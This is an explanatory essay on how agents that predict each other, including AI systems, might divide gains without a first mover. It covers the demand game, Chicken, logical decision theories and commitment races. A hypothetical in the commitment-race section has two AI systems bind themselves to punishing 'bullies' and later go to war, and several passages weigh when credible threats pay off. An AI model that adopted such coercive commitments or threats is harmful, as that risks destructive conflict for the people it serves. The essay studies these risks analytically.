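# Bargaining without a first mover: how agents that choose simultaneously in a logical sense might divide the gains from cooperation

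## What the agents have to settle, and why nobody moves first

Bargaining theory studies how agents divide a gain that they can obtain only together. A buyer and a seller may both profit from a sale at any of a hundred prices, but they have to agree on one. Most of the theory gives the agents a procedure for this, such as making offers in turn or signing an agreement that a court will enforce. A smaller literature, much of it written on the web forum LessWrong since 2009, deals with agents that have no such procedure but whose choices are not independent. They might be two copies of one program, two programs that can read each other's code, or two people who predict each other well.

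The agents choose simultaneously in a logical sense. Each decision depends on reasoning about the other, so even if one agent acts earlier, neither decision is a settled fact to which the other agent can respond. Besides deciding how much an agent should ask for, its designer has to work out whether either agent can commit itself ahead of the other, how tightly their decisions are linked, which outcomes that link makes possible, and which of those outcomes the agent should aim at. The designer also has to know what each side gets if cooperation fails, and needs some way to limit the damage when two agents aim at different outcomes.

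### Two kinds of cooperation problem

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines a game as a decision problem in which the outcome of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. In the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each cooperate or defect. In the version given in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

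Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is best given what the others actually do. Both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they agree on which outcome to aim for, and their only difficulty is reaching it.

A bargaining problem has several efficient outcomes, which the agents rank differently. An outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Together, the efficient outcomes form the Pareto frontier. The disagreement point is the set of payoffs the agents get if they don't agree on a cooperative outcome.

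The two kinds of problem can overlap. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a commenter pointed out that the Prisoner's Dilemma contains a bargaining problem if the agents can randomize their choices. Suppose A cooperates for certain and B defects with probability q. With the payoffs above, A expects 2 − 2q and B expects 2 + q. At q = 1/4, A expects 1.5 and B expects 2.25. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, and no other pair of strategies raises A's payoff without lowering B's. The same holds with the roles reversed. So there is a range of efficient deals, some better for A and some for B, and the commenter saw no good reason to expect ideal reasoners to settle on exactly q = 0.

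### The demand game

The demand game models only the dispute over how to divide the gains. Two agents, A and B, each name a share of 10 units, and each cares only about the units it receives. If the demands total at most 10, each agent gets what it named. Otherwise both get nothing, so the disagreement point is zero for both. The Pareto frontier consists of every pair of demands that totals exactly 10.

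With only three possible demands, the payoffs (A's first) are these:

| | B demands 1 | B demands 5 | B demands 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **A demands 5** | 5, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A demands 9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Every exact split is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose A demands x and B demands 10 − x. If A demands more, the total exceeds 10 and A gets nothing. If A demands less, A gets less than x. So x is A's best response to B's demand, and the same argument applies to B. This holds for any x from 0 to 10, so 9 and 1, 5 and 5, and 7.30 and 2.70 are all equilibria.

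The test rules out some pairs of demands. Two demands of 4 fail because they leave 2 units unclaimed, and either agent could have asked for them. Two demands of 6 fail because both agents get nothing, when either could have got 4 by asking for 4. Two demands of 10 pass, however, because an agent facing a demand of 10 gets nothing whatever it does. Infinitely many efficient equilibria also pass, and the concept of equilibrium gives no reason to prefer one of them. Game theorists use the term equilibrium selection for the problem of working out which of several equilibria agents will play, or should play.

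### What a first mover would change

Suppose A announces a demand of 9 and cannot take it back. B can ask for 1 and get it, or ask for more and get nothing, so B asks for 1. A is a first mover, meaning an agent whose choice is fixed and known, or correctly predicted, before the other agent chooses, so that the other can only respond to it.

Without the announcement, B has nothing to respond to. B's best demand is still 10 minus A's demand, and A's best demand is 10 minus B's, but these are the same equation. It requires only that the demands total 10, and every split satisfies it. A got nine units because the announcement supplied a second equation, not because of any feature of the units or the agents' needs.

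The Ultimatum Game shows that acting first does not always give an agent the advantage. One agent proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both get nothing. The standard answer in economics is that the proposer offers $1 and keeps $9, since a responder who cares only about money prefers $1 to nothing. Arbital describes a responder that refuses every offer below $9, and a proposer that knows this for certain. The proposer's best offer is then $9. The responder gets most of the money despite acting second, because the proposer has to treat the responder's policy as fixed when choosing what to offer.

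### Order in time and logical order

An accurate prediction can thus make a later act come first in the logical sense. Philosophers illustrate this with Parfit's Hitchhiker. A man is dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who reads faces very well will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. He would pay after the ride, but her decision to give it depends on whether he is someone who will pay. Arbital compares this to a central bank that wants markets to believe it will let a reckless institution fail. Traders predict that the bank will rescue the institution, and they act on that prediction before the rescue happens.

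Abram Demski named this second kind of order in *Logical Time* (2018). In his example, a chess player considers moving her bishop, imagines a game in which she does so and loses, and decides against the move. The imagined game comes earlier in logical time than her real move, because the real move depends on it. An agent that predicts something tries to be logically later than the thing it predicts, so two agents that predict each other are competing to be later. Demski adds that being later is not always better. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. A driver does well there to be logically earlier, so that the other predicts she won't swerve and swerves himself. In the demand game, an agent can likewise gain if the other predicts it will demand 9, but there is a risk that both agents try this.

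When each agent's decision depends on a prediction of the other's, neither comes first, and Demski describes the order as a loop. He finds the same loop in the Nash equilibrium, where each agent in effect chooses after the other, and he leaves open whether that is a flaw in the concept. He warns readers to treat logical time as an aid to intuition and says he does not want anyone to define it formally. *Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) uses a similar picture, in which information flows both ways between the agents while each is deciding.

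Like these expressions, "logically simultaneous" describes a situation and is not an established term. A participant in the early online discussions of these theories used nearly the same words, remarking that an agent who moves first in the logical sense wins and then asking what happens if everyone moves simultaneously in that sense. The participant did not define the phrase or answer the question. The phrase is also easy to confuse with an ordinary simultaneous game, in which the players act without seeing each other's moves. In such a game, B's demand is a fact that A does not know, whereas under logically simultaneous choice, A cannot safely assume that B's demand would stay the same if A reasoned its way to a different demand.

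### Four decision theories

How much this matters depends on how an agent should weigh its options. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action a is the sum of the utilities U(o) of each possible outcome o, weighted by the probability of o given a, but the theories differ over what "given a" means.

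Evidential decision theory evaluates an action a using the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which is how likely outcome o would be if the agent learned that it had done a. An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself should then cooperate, because learning that it had cooperated would tell it that the copy had too. Critics object that the theory favors actions that would be good news, even when they don't cause the good outcome. An example on Arbital involves a parasite that makes infected people fonder of cats. Stroking a cat that a vet has cleared cannot infect anyone, but it is evidence of already being infected, so the theory seems to advise against it. Some defenders reply that a person who has already noticed her fondness for cats learns nothing more about whether she is infected from stroking one.

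Causal decision theory instead uses the probability that o would occur if the agent did a, holding fixed everything that a does not physically affect. It recommends stroking the cat. It also recommends defecting against the copy, because the agent's own move does not cause the copy's. Newcomb's Problem is the standard test. A predictor with a perfect record has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. An open box beside it holds $1,000. The causal theorist takes both boxes because the closed one is already full or empty, and gets $1,000.

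The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory. The LessWrong Wiki sums it up as the rule that agents should decide as if they determine the output of the abstract computation they implement. Two copies of an agent run the same computation, so if it returns "cooperate" in one, it returns "cooperate" in both. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) represents the agent as such a computation inside a causal model. He claims that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's Problem, cooperates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and chooses as causal theory prescribes in cases like the one with the cat, where no computation links the act to the bad news.

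Dai's updateless decision theory treats the agent as a program that takes everything it remembers and observes as input and returns an output. The program judges each possible output by its consequences across all the situations it cared about at the start, including those that the input has since ruled out. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100; on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $100. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior beliefs, so it pays, because the expected value of paying was half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Updatelessness is compatible with both of the older readings of "given a", causal and evidential, and the LessWrong post *logical counterfactuals are brittle use conditionals*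 contains a formula for each. Arbital groups the timeless and updateless theories together as logical decision theories.

These disagreements extend to the definition of Nash equilibrium. To check that a split of 5 and 5 is an equilibrium, one holds B's demand at 5 and varies A's. In the discussion under Dai's essay, Yudkowsky rejected this procedure for agents that can predict each other. He argued that holding the other player's choice constant is like holding the contents of the boxes constant in Newcomb's Problem, and that it assumes the answer. Dai held that agents that cannot inspect each other's code have no such link between their choices to rely on, and that the old argument for defection still applies to them. Yudkowsky and Dai can both be right, since their arguments can apply to different pairs of agents.

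### The regress that Yudkowsky described in 2009

In timeless decision theory, an agent considers what else would change if its own output changed. To do this, it needs a rule that gives the other party's decision for each decision of its own. In Newcomb's Problem, the rule is that the opaque box is full if the agent takes only that box and empty if it takes both. There is also such a rule in the case of the driver in the desert. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the other's move is the same as the agent's by symmetry. If a is the agent's action and f(a) is the other's, the agent compares the payoffs of the pairs (a, f(a)) and chooses the best.

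In 2009 Yudkowsky published a short list of problems that his theory could not solve. One has ten agents divide a pie by majority vote, where every winning coalition can be outbid by another. Another is the case where f is not simply given. He started from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where A should not cooperate merely because it predicts that B will. If B cooperates regardless, A gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. A wants to cooperate only if B cooperates if and only if B predicts that A will. B wants the same of A. So A's decision depends on how B's decision depends on A's, while B's depends on how A's depends on B's, and anyone who tries to write out either condition in full has to mention the other again.

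In the demand game the regress runs as follows.

1. A asks what B will do if it predicts a demand of 9. If B would then ask for 1, A should demand 9.
2. But B's response to a predicted 9 is B's own choice. If A can predict it, B does better as an agent that insists on 9 for itself, because A will foresee this and ask for 1.
3. A's readiness to back down before a predicted refusal is A's own choice too. If A holds to 9 regardless, B's insistence leaves B with nothing, and B does better to ask for 1 after all.
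4. Whether B lets itself be moved by A's firmness is, once more, up to B.

At each step, one agent takes the other's way of responding as given and finds the best answer to it. At the next step, that way of responding turns out to be a choice too. The split therefore depends on where the reasoning stops. A gets 9 after step 1, B gets 9 after step 2, and A gets 9 again after step 3. If each agent stops at a step that favors it, both demand 9 and both get nothing. Later writers use the term "commitment race" for agents hurrying to fix their own stopping point before considering the other's.

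Yudkowsky could resolve the regress only where the agents can expect symmetry. If an agent knows that the problem is symmetrical and that the other agent reasons as it does, it can expect the other to reach the mirror image of its own conclusion. This idea is close to what Douglas Hofstadter had earlier called superrationality. It also works for the demand game between two copies of an agent. If both demand x, each gets x when x is at most 5 and nothing when x is more than 5, so both demand 5.

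Suppose the game is slightly lopsided, so that A gets 3 units if the demands clash while B still gets nothing. It is then no longer obvious which demand by B would mirror A's. Equal shares would be 5 units each. Equal gains over the disagreement point would give A 6.5 and B 3.5, leaving each 3.5 above what it would get if the demands clashed. Both divisions treat the agents alike in some way, and symmetry does not determine which one to use. Two copies of one program might still make compatible demands because both would apply the same rule, but programs by different designers might apply different rules.

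The regress combines two difficulties, and researchers have made more progress on the first, which is that if A decides by simulating B, and B by simulating A, neither program ever finishes. Agents can, however, reason about each other without simulation. Arbital describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate even when they use different proof systems. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, explains why their reasoning does not go on forever. The second difficulty is choosing how to divide the gains, and the same article reports no proven solution even for two logical decision theorists in the Ultimatum Game. FairBot's designer had an easier task because mutual cooperation was the obvious target.

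A designer who adapts FairBot to the lopsided demand game has to write a particular split into the program. Suppose A's program demands 6.5 if it can prove that B will demand 3.5, and otherwise demands 10. B's program demands 5 if it can prove that A will demand 5, and otherwise demands 10. As long as their proof systems prove only truths, neither program finds the proof it needs, because the other never makes the required demand. Both programs finish and demand 10, so A gets 3 and B gets 0.

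## Checking whether either agent can gain by committing or by waiting

The two programs would not have clashed if one had moved first. If A had fixed its demand at 6.5 and B had known this, B would have asked for 3.5 and got it. A designer might therefore try to make the agents move in sequence, by having one agent either commit before the other decides or wait and respond. Whether that agent gains depends on what the other does when it predicts the plan.

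### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to concede. In the demand game, A might sign a contract that fines it 10 units if it asks for less than 9. Asking for 5 would then leave A with a net loss of 5. B reads the contract and asks for 1, so A can ask for 9 and avoid the fine.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes for the Center on Long-Term Risk, follows Schelling in using "bargaining" to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. This includes lawsuits and diplomacy as well as haggling over prices.

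The contract works only if A cannot get out of it and B learns of it while B can still change its own demand. A court can enforce the first condition. The second is harder to meet when each agent decides by predicting the other. If B has signed the same kind of contract without knowing about A's, both demand 9 and get nothing.

### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what can happen when both agents see the advantage of committing. He considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation came about, even if someone set up a threat purely to exploit them. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and yield to credible threats themselves. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, but if each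 throws out its wheel without knowing that the other has done so, they crash.

"First" here refers to order in what Demski called logical time, not clock time. Each agent yields to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. Simpler reasoning can count as earlier in this order. Suppose A's program is just "demand 9", while B's program works out A's demand and then picks the best reply. B's calculation contains A's, so A's demand comes first even if A runs its program a year after B does, and A gets 9 units because it did less reasoning.

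An agent that expects this has a reason to stop thinking early. If it goes on to model its opponent, it may find that the opponent is already set on 9, and then it can do no better than ask for 1. But if it stops early, it knows less about what it is committing to. Kokotajlo notes that Dai, Demski and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant had already described this dilemma. He compares it to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game by taking most of a pot or to let the pot grow. Both do well if the pot grows for a long time, but each wants to be the one who ends the game, so each is tempted to end it early. Agents in a commitment race would likewise do better as a group if they learned about each other first, but each gains by committing sooner.

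In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are standard rules for dividing a gain, but they can give different answers. Many years later the systems meet and end up at war, although each had only meant to defend itself.

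A better commitment could have made an exception for opponents with other reasonable rules, but an agent needs time to think of the right exceptions. While it is thinking, it may realize that a certain opponent will threaten it no matter what it does. If the agent is a coward, it will then write an exception for that opponent too.

Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that this is a big problem. He considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, and answers in part that people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. Luckily for them, she couldn't make arbitrary credible commitments, but an agent that can rewrite its own code might be able to.

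Thinking less is not a reliable way to win either. If an agent's decisions resemble its opponent's, it should expect that when it cuts its reasoning short, the opponent will do the same. Both then commit in ignorance, and neither gets ahead. People discussing timeless decision theory had noticed this by 2009.

### Chicken with numbers

Suppose the payoffs in Chicken are as follows, with A's first. To dare is to drive straight on.

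| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Every outcome except the crash is efficient, and the agents rank the efficient ones differently, so this is also a bargaining problem. Mutual swerving is not a Nash equilibrium, since either agent could get 4 by daring. If the agents don't randomize, the only equilibria are the two in which one dares and the other swerves.

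Let p be the probability that B swerves, according to A, and suppose for now that A's choice has no effect on it. Then A's expected payoffs are:

- from daring, 4p;
- from swerving, 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

Daring is better when 4p > 1 + 2p, or p > 1/2. If A puts p at 0.6, it expects 2.4 from daring and 2.2 from swerving, so it dares. If B has the same belief about A, it dares too, and both get 0 instead of the 3 each they would have got by swerving.

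Neither agent miscalculated. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, explains such cases by distinguishing what is optimal ex ante, given what an agent knows when it chooses, from what is optimal ex post, given how things turn out. A crash is always bad ex post, but that doesn't mean capable agents will never risk one. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. He claims only that conflict being harmful isn't enough to rule it out.

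If B might notice a commitment, A can gain by committing to dare even when it thinks B would otherwise probably dare too. Suppose A thinks B will swerve with a probability of only 0.2 if B doesn't notice a commitment. With probability r, B notices A's commitment in time and certainly swerves, because swerving then gives B 1 and daring gives it 0. Committing to dare is worth 4(r + 0.2(1 − r)), or 0.8 + 3.2r, to A, while swerving is worth 1.4. So A should commit if r is above about 0.19.

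B can defend itself by not watching. A driver who wears a blindfold can't react to a missing steering wheel, so an opponent who knows about the blindfold gains nothing by removing the wheel. But if both drivers wear blindfolds, each has only its prior beliefs to go on, and two agents who both believe 0.6 still crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally relied on this defense, arguing that an agent can resist influence by not simulating the other until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. That left the more modest claim that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into a disaster.

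Waiting has the opposite weakness. Suppose A watches what B does, then dares if B swerves and swerves if B dares. A never crashes and gets either 4 or 1. If B still swerved with probability 0.6, A could expect 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.8, which is more than it can expect from daring or swerving without watching. But if B predicts that A will watch and adapt, B does best to dare, and A gets 1. Let q be the probability that B swerves given that A watches. Watching is worth 1 + 3q, which is better than the 2.4 from daring without watching only if q is above 7/15, or about 0.47. Watching is therefore still better if q is moderately below 0.6, but not if A's willingness to adapt makes B much more likely to dare. A designer needs separate estimates of p and q to compare the two plans.

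### Why updateless agents can still crash

An updateless agent seems to have no need to rush to commit. Its prior beliefs fix its policy, so it can take its time to think and still do what it would have wanted to commit to at the start. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent some bad commitments, given two assumptions that he considers big. The agent must be able to follow such a policy when the critical decision arrives and to make this credible to other agents.

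Updateless agents still face the race to commit when they choose a policy. They don't need to avoid information, but they must decide from their prior whether their actions should depend on it. Suppose A's prior assigns probability 0.6 to B swerving against an agent that always dares, but only 0.2 to B swerving against one that adapts to B's move. Always daring then has an expected payoff of 2.4 and adapting has one of 1.6, so A's policy is to dare whatever it learns. If B's prior assigns the same probabilities to A's behavior, B adopts the same policy.

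DiGiovanni points out that this puts the two agents back in simultaneous Chicken, and Demski has made a similar point. Each agent has declined to let its choice depend on the other's, because doing so would weaken its bargaining position. Each will dare if its prior assigns a high enough probability to the other swerving, but the agents may not share a prior, and their priors may not lead to compatible choices.

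In one respect the updateless agents are worse off than ordinary ones. An ordinary agent that sees the other car coming straight at it will swerve and get 1. An updateless agent in the same position keeps driving straight, because always daring was the best policy across all the cases it considered at the start, and B swerved in most of them.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An updateless agent may also be stuck with a prior that omits possibilities it hadn't thought of. Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in 2023, is meant to fix this. When the agent becomes aware of such a possibility, it revises its prior to include it, then follows the policy that looks best from the revised prior. It still doesn't update in the usual way on evidence about which possibility is actual.

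In the lopsided demand game, A gets 3 units after a clash and B gets nothing. Suppose B has settled on a demand of 5 because equal shares is the only impartial rule it has thought of. Later it comes across the rule of equal gains, under which A would demand 6.5 and B would demand 3.5. B asks what it would have done if it had known both rules from the beginning. Suppose it would have given probability x to A demanding 6.5 and 1 − x to A demanding 5. Demanding 5 would then have been worth 5(1 − x) to B, while demanding 3.5 would have been worth 3.5 for certain. If x is above 0.3, B should lower its demand to 3.5. B can do this without learning A's actual demand, so it hasn't rewarded A for being stubborn.

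DiGiovanni agrees that open-minded updatelessness prevents this sort of mistake, in which an agent commits to a conflicting policy simply because it didn't think of some other impartial solution. More generally, it protects against commitments that ignore information or reflection that wouldn't have weakened the agent's bargaining position. This is a good reason to adopt it early, because an agent that has thought about bargaining for only three seconds can bind itself to reconsider as its understanding grows, rather than guess which demand it will approve of later. But it still won't use information that would weaken its position, such as knowledge of the other agent's demand.

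The two kinds of information can be hard to separate. For example, B might first hear about equal gains when A uses them to justify demanding 6.5. It is also hard to imagine what an earlier self would have chosen if it had been as wise as the agent is now. If the agent credits its earlier self with too much of its present knowledge, including that this opponent is going to threaten it, it will conclude that it should have planned to give in, but if it credits its earlier self with too little, it will keep a plan that it can now see is foolish.

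### Looking first and backing down

Unlike drivers in Chicken, agents that can read each other's programs can make commitments that depend on what the other program does, so it is less obvious why their demands should ever clash. In a later post, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni asks what could go wrong even if such commitments are fully credible and neither agent has private information it can't share. He considers several ways the agents might try to guarantee compatible demands, two of which are attempts to adapt to the other agent.

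One way B might try to gain is to read A's program before choosing its own. Suppose A has registered its program on a trusted server where B can read it. B can then ask for whatever A's program leaves. But A can write its program to demand more if B visited the server before locking in its own program. A has an incentive to do this because, if B looked, it probably wanted to adapt to A's demands, and an agent that adapts is more likely to concede.

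Say A's program demands 9 from an agent that has looked. B thinks that with probability s the program demands only 5 from an agent that hasn't looked, and that otherwise it demands 9 from everyone. If B looks, it gets 1. If it doesn't look and demands 5, its expected payoff is 5s. Not looking is better whenever s is above 0.2, so B might choose to stay ignorant even when it thinks a clash is more likely than not.

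DiGiovanni notes that A could monitor the server and, once B has visited, lock in a program that always makes high demands, so A doesn't need a program that can detect whether B has looked. B might try to look in secret, but this only helps if A doesn't suspect it. If A thinks most agents in B's position will peek, it has a reason to demand more from all of them.

B can instead choose its program without looking at A's, but have the program back down. The program starts with a demand of 5 and asks for less if this would clash with A's demand. A again has an incentive to add a clause, this time one that demands more from any program that backs down. A demand of 9 gets A all 9 units if B's program will go down to 1, but nothing if B's program always demands 5.

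B could limit how far its program backs down. If the program never demands less than 4, A can get at most 6, but the program will clash with any demand above 6. The further B's program will back down to avoid a clash, the more A can safely demand. DiGiovanni notes that this problem doesn't affect renegotiation programs, which adjust only if the counterpart demands no more than it would have without the adjustment.

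DiGiovanni argues that neither method guarantees compatible demands, since an agent willing to accept some risk may prefer not to use it. He does not claim that clashes are inevitable or that it is rational to risk them. He also doubts that the agents can rely on having similar decision procedures, or that they will reach a Nash equilibrium, since they have a reason not to learn each other's strategies in advance.

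He also objects to explaining B's behavior by saying that B reasons as if it moves first, perhaps in logical time. Taken literally, this might suggest that B should ignore every offer from A, even one that would only make conflict less costly for both, because responding would mean moving second. The server example doesn't support that conclusion, since B loses by looking only because A has a reason to raise its demand against agents that look. B has to consider separately whether learning each piece of information would give A such a reason. If B learns that there are 8 units to divide rather than 10, for instance, it can lower its demand without giving A a reason to ask for a larger share.

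### Refusing to reward the first to commit

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. In his view, a sensible agent responds to an unfair demand in a way that leaves the other agent no better off than if it had made a fair one. An agent then gains nothing by committing first, however early. He is especially suspicious of any argument implying that the agent with less computing power should win. DiGiovanni quotes a related argument by Udell that an agent can win a race against an opponent like Yudkowsky only by accident, by committing before it understands why commitments are valuable.

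Derek Parfit examined a similar policy in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people live on an island and can see each other's dispositions. One makes himself always carry out his threats, and enslaves the other with a bomb that could destroy the island. The slave then makes himself always ignore threats, which frees him because threatening him is now pointless. But one day the first man forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, but not to act on it in this case. A defender of updateless decision theory would reject Parfit's conclusion, which judges the act separately from the policy. Even so, the policy protected the man only as long as the first man remembered it.

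We can use Chicken to estimate when resisting a commitment is worth the risk. Suppose B swerves if A swerves, but swerves with a probability of just under 3/4 if A has committed to daring. A then expects just under 4 × 3/4 = 3 from committing and gets 3 from swerving, so it no longer has any reason to commit. But if A has already committed and can't reconsider, B expects only about 0.75 from resisting, compared with 1 from swerving for certain.

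Now suppose that a share d of B's possible opponents predict B's policy and choose their best reply to it, while the rest dare whatever B does. B's approximate payoffs are:

| B's policy | Opponent predicts B and adapts | Opponent always dares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in to a committed opponent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resist as described | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 + 2.25d |
| Always dare | 4 | 0 | 4d |

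Resisting is better than giving in when d is above 1/9. This supports Yudkowsky, because it means that B should resist even if only a small minority of opponents will adapt to its policy. But when d is above 3/7, or about 43 percent, B does better still by always daring. The same reasoning that supports resisting bullies therefore also supports becoming a bully if B is confident that most of its opponents will adapt.

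Yudkowsky could reply that sensible opponents won't adapt to a bully in this way, because they will resist too. Against an agent that resists, always daring gets B just under 3, while swerving gets it 3, so bullying is slightly worse than swerving if nearly everyone resists. But resistance then works well because other agents have adopted it, and those agents also have to agree on what counts as bullying. Agreement is easy in symmetric Chicken, where mutual swerving is the obvious fair outcome. In the lopsided demand game, an agent that believes in equal gains and one that believes in equal shares could each take the other for a bully.

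DiGiovanni objects more generally that an agent that resists unfair demands is counting on its opponent to choose a policy in response to its own. Yet the agent has refused to choose its own policy in response to the opponent's, because it doesn't want to be exploited. It can't be very confident that the opponent hasn't reasoned the same way. The opponent might even punish agents whose standard of fairness differs from its own, in the hope that they will change their standard. An agent that commits to a high demand on this basis may have started with a prior on which most others give in. It needn't be confused about the value of commitments, which is Udell's explanation.

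Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure than Yudkowsky that it has a good solution even in theory. He thinks agents might just keep trying to make the cleverest commitments they can as quickly as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation mixed in. Yudkowsky has agreed that there is a basic structural problem that he doesn't know how to resolve. He says he was describing properties a solution ought to have, and that he doesn't have a way to derive one from first principles.

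## Working out how far the two decisions are linked

An agent that gains nothing by committing or by waiting may still learn about the other agent from its own reasoning. If A and B reason alike, A's conclusion is evidence of B's. A designer needs to know how strong this link must be to justify changing A's choice, and whether it helps the agents divide the gains from cooperation as well as obtain them.

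### Superrationality

Hofstadter named this idea superrationality in a 1983 article about a game he had tried on friends and colleagues. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives a simplified version. Twenty people who can't communicate each reply to a letter with either C or D. Sending C adds $2 to every other player's winnings, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D. But each player gets $38 if everyone sends C and only $5 if everyone sends D.

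The letter adds that the organizer picked all twenty for their skill at reasoning about odd problems like this one. Hofstadter concluded that they should send C. If the problem has a right answer, good reasoners will all find it, so they will all make the same choice, and they do better if that choice is C. He compared them to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. A child who gets 39 can be fairly sure that her classmates will too, though her answer doesn't cause theirs.

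Oesterheld prefers to start from the players' similarity, because they rarely have an organizer to vouch for their rationality. Two exact copies in the same circumstances will do the same thing, rational or not, provided they don't decide at random. Near copies who differ only in a childhood memory or their skill at basketball will very probably do the same. The link weakens once the differences affect their reasoning, and he doubts it is often very strong between real people.

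Even a perfect link does not let an agent pick any rule it likes for everyone. A player called Dennis would do best if everyone followed the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But he likes this rule only because he is Dennis, so a player called Dana who reasons the same way will choose a rule that exempts Dana. Similarly, in the demand game, if A settles on "A gets 9" because that is best for A, a similar B settles on "B gets 9", and both get nothing.

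### How strong the link must be

Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Let q be the probability that B acts as A does, whichever way A acts. Then A's expected payoffs are:

- from cooperating, 3q;
- from defecting, q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better when 7q > 5, that is, when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. B would match A half the time by tossing a fair coin, so the link has to produce matches much more often than chance, but it can fall well short of certainty. With the Arbital payoffs used earlier (3, 2, 1 and 0), the threshold is 3/4.

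A weaker link is enough when there are more players. In the twenty-player game, sending C costs a player $5, so it is worthwhile if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5. Each of the other 19 would have to be about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Oesterheld is mainly interested in universes containing vast numbers of similar reasoners, where much weaker links could matter. Two bargainers need a stronger link because each one's choice is linked to only one other player's.

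The number q can also be misleading, because agents can match for reasons unrelated to any link. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, separates agents that share one's decision procedure from those whose choices are independent of one's own. To apply this distinction to two players, suppose that B shares A's procedure with probability k, in which case B does whatever A does. Otherwise B cooperates with probability g, whatever A does. Cooperating is then better for A when 3k > 1 + (1 − k)g.

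If unlinked agents cooperate half the time, A should cooperate only if k is above 3/7, which is equivalent to q being above 5/7. The threshold for k is 1/3 if unlinked agents never cooperate and 1/2 if they always do, because A gains more by defecting against a reliable cooperator. Two agents that have cooperated in every game so far have matched every time, but they would have the same record if k were 0 and g were 1, in which case A should defect. To estimate k, a designer needs to know something about how B decides, as well as what B has done.

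### The tickle defense

Sometimes agents match because of a shared trait that each can observe in itself. Suppose a manufacturer builds A and B to the same design, which is either generous or guarded with equal probability. Generous agents cooperate 90 percent of the time and guarded ones 10 percent, and the two decide independently of each other. An observer who doesn't know the design should expect them to match with probability 0.82, well above 5/7.

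But suppose A can read its own design. If the design is generous, B will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever A does, so A expects 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. If the design is guarded, A expects 0.3 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. So A should defect either way, because once A knows the design, it learns nothing more about B from its own choice.

Philosophers call this the tickle defense of evidential decision theory. The "tickle" is the urge through which a hidden cause affects a person's behavior, such as the fondness for cats in the parasite example. Oesterheld compares acting on an urge you have already noticed to finding a wet lawn when you know the sprinkler has been on. The wet lawn then gives you no reason to think it has rained.

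DiGiovanni uses the tickle defense to argue that causal and evidential theories seldom disagree in everyday life. Nate Soares had argued that they often do, because people's expressions and manner reveal how they make decisions. One of his examples is a job candidate whose boldness both shows in her manner and affects her decisions. DiGiovanni replies that if she has already come across as shy, she can't change that by choosing a bold action for what it would indicate about her. Resolving beforehand to be bold does help, but through ordinary causation. He claims only that people probably know their own motives well enough for the defense to work.

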